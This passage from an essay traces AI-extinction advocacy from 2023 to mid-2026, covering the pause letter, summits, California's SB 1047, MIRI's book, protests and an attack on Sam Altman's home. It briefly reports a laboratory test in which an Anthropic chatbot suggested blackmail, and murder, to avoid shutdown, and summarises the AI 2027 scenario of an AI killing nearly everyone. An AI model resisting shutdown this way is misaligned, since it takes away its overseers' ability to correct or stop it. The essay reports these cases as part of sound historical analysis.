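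FLI claimed some success with governments. It noted that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the US Federal Trade Commission in the same week to stop new GPT releases, and described this as part of a momentum far beyond its own efforts. The centre's president had signed FLI's letter, so the complaint was hardly independent of the campaign. FLI also said that UNESCO had used the letter to urge countries to adopt its own principles on AI ethics, but UNESCO had agreed those principles in 2021 and was already promoting them.

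The letter's effect on attention is easier to believe, but it is hard to measure because reporters were already writing about GPT-4 and the new chatbots from Microsoft and Google. For several weeks, though, they also asked whether the whole AI industry should stop, a question that product launches do not normally raise. FLI probably influenced what people discussed more than how much they discussed it.

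### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, of whom 37 contributed views, including 21 who spoke to them directly. The study was coursework, and Struckman and Kupiec admit that the sample was very small and biased. It also leaves out nearly everyone who declined to sign, but it is still better evidence of what signatories thought than the letter itself.

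Almost none of them had signed with much hope of a pause. They wanted the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, but valued it as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. An anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious.

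Only a few shared FLI's concern about extinction. One was James Koppel, a software engineer, who argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. The rest talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, the concentration of power and people's attachment to chatbots. But Vardi, who thought doomsday was "not upon us", was one of three people who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Some people were therefore willing to consider drastic remedies without accepting the advocates' main reason for them.

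As in 2015, the people FLI brought together signed for different reasons, so the letter is poor evidence of influence on beliefs.

### An article in TIME and a protest group

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. On 29 March he wrote in TIME that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. MIRI's later draft treaty includes a similar cap and specifies a figure for it.

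In the most notorious passage, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Many people took him to be recommending nuclear strikes. Over the next two days he explained that he meant conventional strikes, which the members should be willing to carry out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He also distinguished lawful force by states from violence by individuals, and accepted his critics' point that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

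A reporter soon raised the article at a White House press briefing. In a forum discussion titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, effective altruists argued about whether the article had helped. One commenter expected it to damage their credibility with people who liked the idea of alignment but still wanted to use AI. Another replied that extreme demands can increase support for moderate groups. A third thought the article's plan made sense for someone who was 99% sure of doom, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20%, as the commenter did. If the chance of disaster from AI is low enough, a policy that risks nuclear war could kill more people than it saves.

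One participant showed the article to four friends outside the movement. The first could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted the experts enough to favour slowing down. The second also wanted safeguards, but found the article overwrought and its argument incomplete. The sample is too small to prove much, but the friends' reactions suggest why the article could frighten readers it had not convinced.

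Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found the protest group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) traces the group's name to FLI's letter. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It later protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024, and in thirteen countries that May. The early protests usually drew a few dozen people at most, but they gave people with no research career or large fortune a way to take part, which the advocates had barely offered before.

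### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept the statement to 22 words so that people who disagreed about the exact danger, or about what to do, could all sign. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," he told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. He thought a long list would dilute the message. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists creating "common knowledge" as an aim. A researcher who worries in private may assume that colleagues would laugh. Once hundreds of researchers have signed the same sentence, each knows that the others worry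 too, and that everyone else knows it.

The center first sent the statement to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then spread through the AI companies, and some employees signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This avoided the trouble FLI had had with false names. More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton and Bengio. Yann LeCun and Meta's other leaders did not sign. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who had signed the pause letter, was also missing at first, according to The Decoder's *Existential risk*.

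The three chief executives could sign this statement much more easily than the pause letter. A pause would have lost their companies money and perhaps their lead, whereas the statement committed them to nothing. Because it gives no probability, date or remedy, someone who puts the risk at 1% and wants companies to need licences can agree with it, as can someone who puts the risk at 90% and wants a ban.

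The statement is good evidence that industry leaders took the danger seriously, but weak evidence that the center had persuaded them. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for people who had voiced their concern only in private. Altman had already voiced his publicly. He had asked a Senate committee for regulation that month, and a week before the statement he and two colleagues had proposed an international agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Hinton and Bengio have said that the abilities of recent chatbots changed their minds.

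The center made the subject look more respectable. Its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, gave this as its aim. Politicians responded within days. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". Pollsters also began to ask voters whether they agreed with the statement.

### Britain changes its mind

In March 2023 the British government published an AI policy paper that dealt with existential risk only briefly, describing it as high impact but low probability. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". The center's statement followed six days later. In June Sunak announced that Britain would hold the first international summit on AI safety.

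Some links between the advocates and this change are on record. The government set up an AI taskforce with £100 million and chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had published an essay in April on the need to slow the race to "God-like AI", to chair it. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had grown out of the advocates' network, joined the taskforce's advisory board. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reports that the government also chose his centre as one of its technical partners, and that Holden Karnofsky was advising it. The advisory board also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so effective altruists were not the only people with access.

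These appointments show that the government wanted the advocates' advice, but they do not show that the advocates first persuaded Sunak to seek it. He met the chief executives before he appointed Hogarth, and he had other reasons to hold a summit, including the hope that Britain would become a centre for AI regulation. The chief executives may have given him the idea, and all three ran companies that the advocates' donors had supported. The advocates therefore did influence Sunak, but partly indirectly, and nobody has shown which conversation mattered most.

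The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also warned of losing control of these models through failures of "alignment with human intent". Ten years earlier, hardly anyone outside the advocates' circle had used "alignment" in this sense.

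The declaration is the clearest case from these years of the advocates' ideas appearing in an agreement between governments, although it was not binding and did not mention superintelligence or extinction. PauseAI protested outside the meeting.

Britain turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for dangerous abilities, and the United States announced its own. The summit also had some effect on the leading AI companies, which the British government had asked beforehand to publish their safety policies. Anthropic had just adopted a policy that drew on advice from Christiano's centre. In it, the company described dangerous capabilities and promised to stop training stronger models if it could not yet handle them safely. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write similar policies. These policies are the best evidence from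 the period that advocates affected how companies build AI, but each company set its own thresholds, and no outsider could enforce them.

### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen people working on AI policy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Many had come through the Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship programme. Bordelon argued that they belonged to a network pushing policymakers to prioritise the risk of an AI apocalypse. He thought this might crowd out other worries and benefit the big AI companies, some of which had ties to the network.

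The money and the jobs are publicly documented. Fortune (2023), summarising the story, called the influence covert. That seems too strong, because Open Philanthropy published its grants, but a voter who phoned a senator's office would still not have known who was paying its AI adviser.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had a stake. Horizon answers in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that its programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it does not select fellows for their opinions. This does not fully answer the objection, because people who apply for an AI fellowship funded by effective altruists are more likely than most to share the funders' concerns, even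 if interviewers never ask about them.

Outside funding for congressional staff was not unusual. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supported another group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congress has few technical experts and welcomes free help, which makes the fellowships less scandalous but also explains how a small grant could buy so much access.

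The fellows' effect on policy is harder to identify. Critics pointed to proposals that developers of advanced AI should need a government licence, but Altman had publicly asked the Senate for licences, so senators could have heard of the idea without the fellows. The claim of influence is stronger for President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, which is hostile to the advocates, reports that the RAND Corporation heavily shaped the order and had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had also sat on Horizon's advisory board. Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

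RAND has advised the US government since the 1940s and did not need Open Philanthropy's money to be heard. The grant could have affected whom RAND hired and what its staff worked on. Showing that the grant affected the order would require drafts or testimony linking a particular clause to the people it funded.

By the spring of 2024 the industry had organised against them. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign in Washington, joined by Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch, according to a Politico report quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. The report also says that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, changed his mind. In 2023 he had said that advanced AI "freaked" him out and had called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would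 prevent. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published a plan for AI that concentrated on innovation, though Frazier points out that it had a section on safeguards. Congress passed no law on the dangers of frontier AI.

### Lawyers for future people

The advocates' own lawyers struggled with Lieu's question. Bliss's *Existential Advocacy*, the first empirical study of these lawyers, draws on interviews with 53 people and time spent inside the Legal Priorities Project, a research group on law and existential risk. One interviewee said lawmakers tend to respond to the subject by asking how they can think about it "when we've got so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

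These lawyers wanted to represent future generations. Most lawyers who campaign for social change have clients or communities who can tell them when they have gone wrong, but future generations cannot. According to Bliss, the lawyers instead used formal methods to choose goals and strategies and to guard against their own biases. He considers this an innovation but thinks it made other lawyers and the wider public harder to mobilise.

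Bliss writes that the movement had entered law and politics only in the previous couple of years and had already helped to establish legal mechanisms on AI safety. His interviews are better evidence of how advocates approached lawmakers than of how many they convinced. The crocodile remark suggests that many lawmakers gave the argument lower priority than problems voters were already complaining about, rather than rejecting it.

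### California's SB 1047

The advocates had their best chance of a law in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose or promote it. One sponsor of this bill was the Center for AI Safety's political arm, so the advocates' link to it was direct. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

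The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. Probably no model then on sale was large enough. In its final form, it required developers of such models to:

- write, publish and follow a safety plan
- keep the ability to shut the model down
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure
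- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours
- protect employees who reported dangers.

The attorney general could sue a developer who broke these rules. The bill did not mention superintelligence, but its definition of critical harm included serious crimes that a model might commit with little human oversight. That let the advocates address loss of control without asking legislators to believe in an intelligence explosion.

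Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and many start-ups opposed it. So did academics who relied on freely downloadable models, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. Their main objection was that a developer who publishes a model cannot shut down other people's copies or control how they alter it. Fear of liability might therefore stop companies from publishing models at all. Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, which made it easier for a Democratic governor to reject.

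Wiener amended the bill in August, partly in response to Anthropic. He dropped a planned new regulator and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He also clarified that the original developer would not be responsible for a model that someone else had spent more than $10 million modifying. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill, although Altman had asked for regulation the year before. It argued that Congress should make such rules, but Congress was not making any at the time.

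In 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. Altman's company, OpenAI, and Google, which owns Hassabis's DeepMind, later opposed a bill that would have required safety plans and audits, while Amodei's company, Anthropic, cautiously supported it. Accepting the danger was fairly consistent with thinking the bill badly written, but the episode shows that the statement had committed its signatories to very little.

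The bill passed the State Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, and so would apply strict rules to a large system doing simple tasks but none to a small one making risky decisions.

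The first objection soon looked stronger, because DeepSeek-R1, released less than four months later, was among the most capable models in the world and had used about a twenty-fifth of the computing in the bill's threshold. But if smaller models are also dangerous, the natural answer is to regulate more models, and most of the bill's opponents wanted the state to regulate fewer. The strength of the second objection depends on the law's purpose. Rules based on use make sense for an AI that screens job applicants, but less sense for a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, because that person would not register the use.

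Newsom had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month, covering subjects such as deepfakes and disclosure, so he was willing to regulate the industry, at least where the harms were already visible. The advocates had written a bill on catastrophic risk and won large majorities for it in both houses, but they had yet to show that they could beat the industry when a single politician with national ambitions had the final say.

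### Paris

France held the next big summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. An international panel commissioned by the Bletchley summit and chaired by Bengio had just published a long report on the risks of advanced AI, but the leaders gave it little attention. PauseAI held a larger international protest than it had for Seoul, with new groups in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

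Donald Trump had taken office three weeks before the summit and revoked Biden's executive order on his first day. He sent Vice-President JD Vance to Paris, where Vance told the summit, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which barely addressed catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Britain gave the text's limited coverage of national security as one of its reasons. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

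AI had advanced since Bletchley in 2023, but governments in Paris were no more worried about losing control of it, so progress alone does not explain their concern. Elections had replaced Biden and Sunak with leaders who cared more about growth and competition with China. The advocates had relied on a few sympathetic people at the top of two governments, and had too little support among voters to make the new leaders continue their predecessors' work.

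Some of what advocates had helped to create survived. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the institute kept its staff and continued testing whether new models could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

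## 2025 to mid-2026: the campaign to prohibit superintelligence

After the Paris summit, the advocates had few allies in government. MIRI had already stopped relying on quiet persuasion, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and several newer groups also took their case to the public. Most of them now wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence, whereas their main demand had previously been safety plans and tests.

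### MIRI loses hope in research

MIRI now says on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". It came to this view in stages. In 2017 its researchers began an ambitious new alignment programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". This was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, but a few months earlier Yudkowsky had written in earnest that the situation looked "incredibly grim".

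In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) said it would probably put policy and public communication ahead of research. Progress in AI had helped to cause the campaign and had given it an audience. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some staff more than they expected, which suggested that less time remained. The public had also been more willing to listen than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their estimates of the chance of doom. MIRI's leaders still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but they rated every other plan lower.

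Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research than to publicity. She expected more from persuading scientific advisers and the people who run AI companies than from new laws in the next one to three years. A commenter on the update doubted that alignment research was hopeless, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach. The commenter noted that physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein found a better way to think about light.

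That is a fair reason for someone to continue the research, but it helps little if superintelligence arrives first. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away.

The communications plan that MIRI (2024) published in May aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere. MIRI distrusted ordinary lawmaking because it expected politicians to bargain any useful law down to nothing. California's SB 1047 fits this description fairly well, since legislators removed its proposed regulator that summer and the governor still vetoed it. MIRI thought politicians would pass a strong enough law only if they believed that superintelligence would kill them and their children. In the meantime, it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical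 means to halt development if they later decided to.

Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It replied that many organisations were already doing that, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it," it wrote, referring to the range of ideas that politicians treat as respectable. MIRI left protests to other groups and planned a short book for general readers. It also hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already limited.

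### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the first part explains why AI is dangerous, the second tells a story about how a disaster might happen, and the third discusses what to do. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares called it "our big push to get the world onto a different track". He asked supporters to order early because advance orders count towards first-week sales and so could help the book reach the bestseller lists.

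The book reached number 7 on the New York Times list for print and electronic non-fiction and number 8 for hardcovers, according to a supporter's post, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. A reader replied that the book had few reviews on Amazon and wondered what the ranking meant. The question was reasonable, because a ranking compares a book only with others on sale that week. Advance orders had stood at about 5,000. In its end-of-year appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) gave the ranking but no sales total, and said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book had earned.

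*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, drew endorsements from people who rarely agree, including Yoshua Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Reviewers were divided. Transformer's *Book Review* argued that the book should be a wake-up call but described it as a chore to read. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complained of examples that did not quite make sense and premises that Yudkowsky and Soares never fully explained. She mainly criticised them for not changing their minds when the evidence changes.

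A commenter under MIRI's appeal took up her point, writing that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI, in which programmers write out rules and facts, was a more likely route to human-level AI than the neural networks that have since succeeded. The commenter had looked for an explanation of when and why he changed his mind and found none. This is a good reason to distrust his forecasts about technology, but a weaker objection to the book's argument, part of which applies only to neural networks because nobody can set their goals by hand.

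Some effective altruists worried that the message would do harm even if it was partly right. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant thought people might give up if they concluded that a worldwide ban lasting decades would never happen. The participant had tried to persuade a rich acquaintance, who could have doubled the field's philanthropic income, to fund AI safety. The acquaintance took the danger seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI. The participant was still undecided whether the book did more good than harm.

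MIRI was encouraged that several members of Congress had told its staff the book had affected their thinking, and that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had drawn millions of views. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that in February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met the two men at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. These events show access and attention, but they are weaker evidence of changed minds, since politicians are often polite to authors and MIRI is reporting on its own work. In the same appeal, MIRI said that it needed to hire someone to measure which of its arguments were effective.

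MIRI grew little during the campaign. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, roughly as much as in earlier years, and had about seven people working full-time on communications. It was trying to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years. When a commenter asked what earlier donations had achieved, an employee, speaking personally, called the book a "slam dunk" and said that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been worth trying but had produced essentially nothing.

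### "AI 2027"

Five months before the book appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, published a scenario called "AI 2027" with four co-authors. It gives dates for the intelligence explosion that Good described. An American company automates its own AI research during 2027 while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time and people stay in control.

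The authors offered the scenario as a forecast and did not recommend the happier ending as a plan. It was still advocacy in the broad sense, because they hoped a detailed story would make people take the danger seriously. It was free to read online and gave reporters and officials something definite to argue about, which Good's four steps did not provide.

JD Vance was the scenario's best-known reader. In May 2025, three months after his speech in Paris, the vice-president told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. It had not won him over to slowing down, and he wondered whether an American pause would simply let China get ahead. Less is known about ordinary readers, and even a count of website visits would not show how many people finished the story or believed it.

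### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, FLI released a thirty-word statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place until scientists had reached a broad consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. The statement is almost as short as the Center for AI Safety's from 2023.

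FLI's position had changed considerably since its 2015 letter, which did not mention superintelligence. But in its new conditions for lifting the prohibition, FLI did not specify how many scientists make a consensus or which country's public has to agree. People could therefore sign whether they expected researchers to solve alignment in five years or the prohibition to last forever.

The first signatories were a more mixed group than FLI had ever assembled. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had signed earlier warnings, signed again. So did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Hardin, writing for FLI, also lists the former Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman Mike Mullen, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and the Pope's adviser on AI. Some researchers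 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one, which would have committed them to stopping something their companies were trying to do.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and almost 65,000 by the end of the month in *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. An undated count on the campaign's site, *Statement on Superintelligence*, stood at 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI later listed 134,015 on a page that it updated in or after late March 2026. About half of those signatures came in the first ten days, when the statement was in the news. The total is nearly five times what the pause letter had collected after six weeks. It shows that a ban had supporters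 well beyond the advocates' old circle, but not how common the view is, because people chose whether to sign.

FLI had commissioned a national poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the existing lack of rules. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, took the last figure to mean that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support this, because people who did not favour the existing lack of rules could still want American companies to develop superintelligence first, or have no opinion. The relevant figure is the 64%, which is already a majority.

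A working prohibition would require much more than FLI's thirty-word statement sets out. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI would put the United States and China at the head of an executive council. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require official approval and monitoring for those of more than 10²². Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips and would interview researchers, of whom perhaps tens of thousands have the relevant skills. Countries that refused would face sanctions and possibly stronger measures. The restrictions might last for decades, until alignment researchers had a long record of success. Scher and colleagues admit that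 the world would lose some benefits of AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse the new surveillance powers, but they consider superintelligence worse. Most signatories of FLI's statement have never said whether they would accept these measures.

### What unions and churches got

After collecting a list of famous names, FLI tried to build an alliance of organisations. In January 2026 about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else was coming. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a report from The Verge reprinted by the Institute for Family Studies, they included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, progressives who had urged Sanders to run for president, and supporters of Trump. The report puts the meeting in early January, but the Future of Life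 Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the dates 26 to 28 January.

On 4 March FLI published the result. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the number of principles as 33, while AFP's report in Dawn, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), gives it as 34. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, endorsed it. The Congress of Christian Leaders also endorsed it, and Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, did so in a personal capacity.

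One principle in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the advocates' main demand, a prohibition on superintelligence, with both conditions and in nearly the same words. Other principles require an off-switch for powerful systems and forbid designs that let an AI copy itself, improve itself without supervision or resist shutdown.

Churches and family groups also gained from the text, which says that AI should not supplant family, friendship or "faith communities" and must not restrict religious practice. It would stop companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and would make executives criminally liable for some products aimed at children. It would also deny legal personhood to AI systems, which suits religious conservatives who believe that human beings have a special status.

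The unions gained less that they could use in disputes with employers. The preamble warns that companies plan to replace people in most jobs, and the principles call for widely shared prosperity and for democratic support before AI transforms work. But the text does not mention collective bargaining, redundancy or retraining. Actors at least got a demand for clear labels on AI-generated material that people could mistake for human work. The unions probably benefited most from appearing alongside conservative Christians who share their complaint about AI firms and can reach Republican politicians unwilling to talk to unions.

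The list of endorsing organisations has hundreds of entries, but some are tiny businesses and some appear twice, so the big unions and religious bodies matter far more than the total. An organisation could also endorse the declaration and still disagree about the advocates' role. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, endorsed it, but a few weeks later its president, Merve Hickok, complained in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that the flood of money to opposing camps had polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights.

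In February, FLI polled 1,004 likely voters on the principles by asking them to choose between pairs of opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). Human control of AI was the most popular principle, with 83% support, and 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it was proven safe. FLI also ran an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million.

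Some advocates thought such alliances were a mistake. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a movement that tries to address everyone's complaints may lose sight of the one that should be central. Demands that attract wide support, such as a halt to building data centres, do not always make good policy either, and he thought advocates could lose their reputation for expertise if they ran a popular campaign badly. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political group that endorsed the declaration, replied that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and will listen to whichever organised groups turn up.

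The declaration's superintelligence clause survived negotiation with dozens of groups that had other priorities, but politicians can take up the popular clauses and ignore that one. Five days after publishing the declaration, FLI announced a partnership with Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. They would train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI, focusing mainly on chatbot companions. This work may be useful, but it does little to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

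### Marches, hunger strikes and paid videos

PauseAI has kept to legal protest. Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, and Soares both spoke at a march called Stop the AI Race in San Francisco in March 2026. The marchers gathered outside Anthropic's office. Transformer estimated that there were between a few dozen and a couple of hundred of them, mostly white men. Their signs included "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke about the chips that run AI. They demanded that the companies commit to pausing if all the others did. This is hard to turn into a slogan, but it is a reasonable request because no company would have to fall behind by agreeing to it.

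Stop AI, a smaller group that wants a permanent ban, prefers civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested some of them. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had taken part in the blockades, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. Michaël Trazzi, a video maker who later organised the San Francisco march, began another outside Google DeepMind in London. Both strikes attracted reporters, but neither company changed its plans. A hunger strike works by shaming its target in front of people who sympathise with the striker, but most people who walked past those offices in 2025 had probably never heard of the strikers' demand.

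ControlAI, a British non-profit, has put more effort into persuading legislators. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is a firmer result than drawing a crowd, because each parliamentarian is on record and voters can ask them about it later. However, they risked little by backing the call, and the government had not introduced an AI bill by the middle of 2026.

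ControlAI also pays people with large online audiences to make videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. FLI had funded 30 projects of this kind by April 2026, and its application form gives a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley runs an eight-week training programme for established video makers, including one who had previously made videos about romance novels. At least 60% of what fellows publish during the programme must be about AI's effects on society.

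Views measure attention, and they depend partly on how alarming a title is. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI danger, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's research paper. The video then drew 10 million views. The detail was real, but viewers who saw only the title would not have known that it came from a laboratory test.

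A sponsored presenter does not necessarily believe the message. ControlAI reached Hank Green's audience by sponsoring his programme, but it did not win his support. He told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the other side seriously. His doubts may have made the episode more persuasive to sceptical viewers.

The sums are small by the standards of American politics. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs funded by AI investors and executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, over nine times FLI's advertising budget.

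### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Between three and four in the morning on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Earlier in the year he had written online about death and about existential risk from AI, and a blog in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Within two days police also arrested two people on suspicion of shooting at the house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

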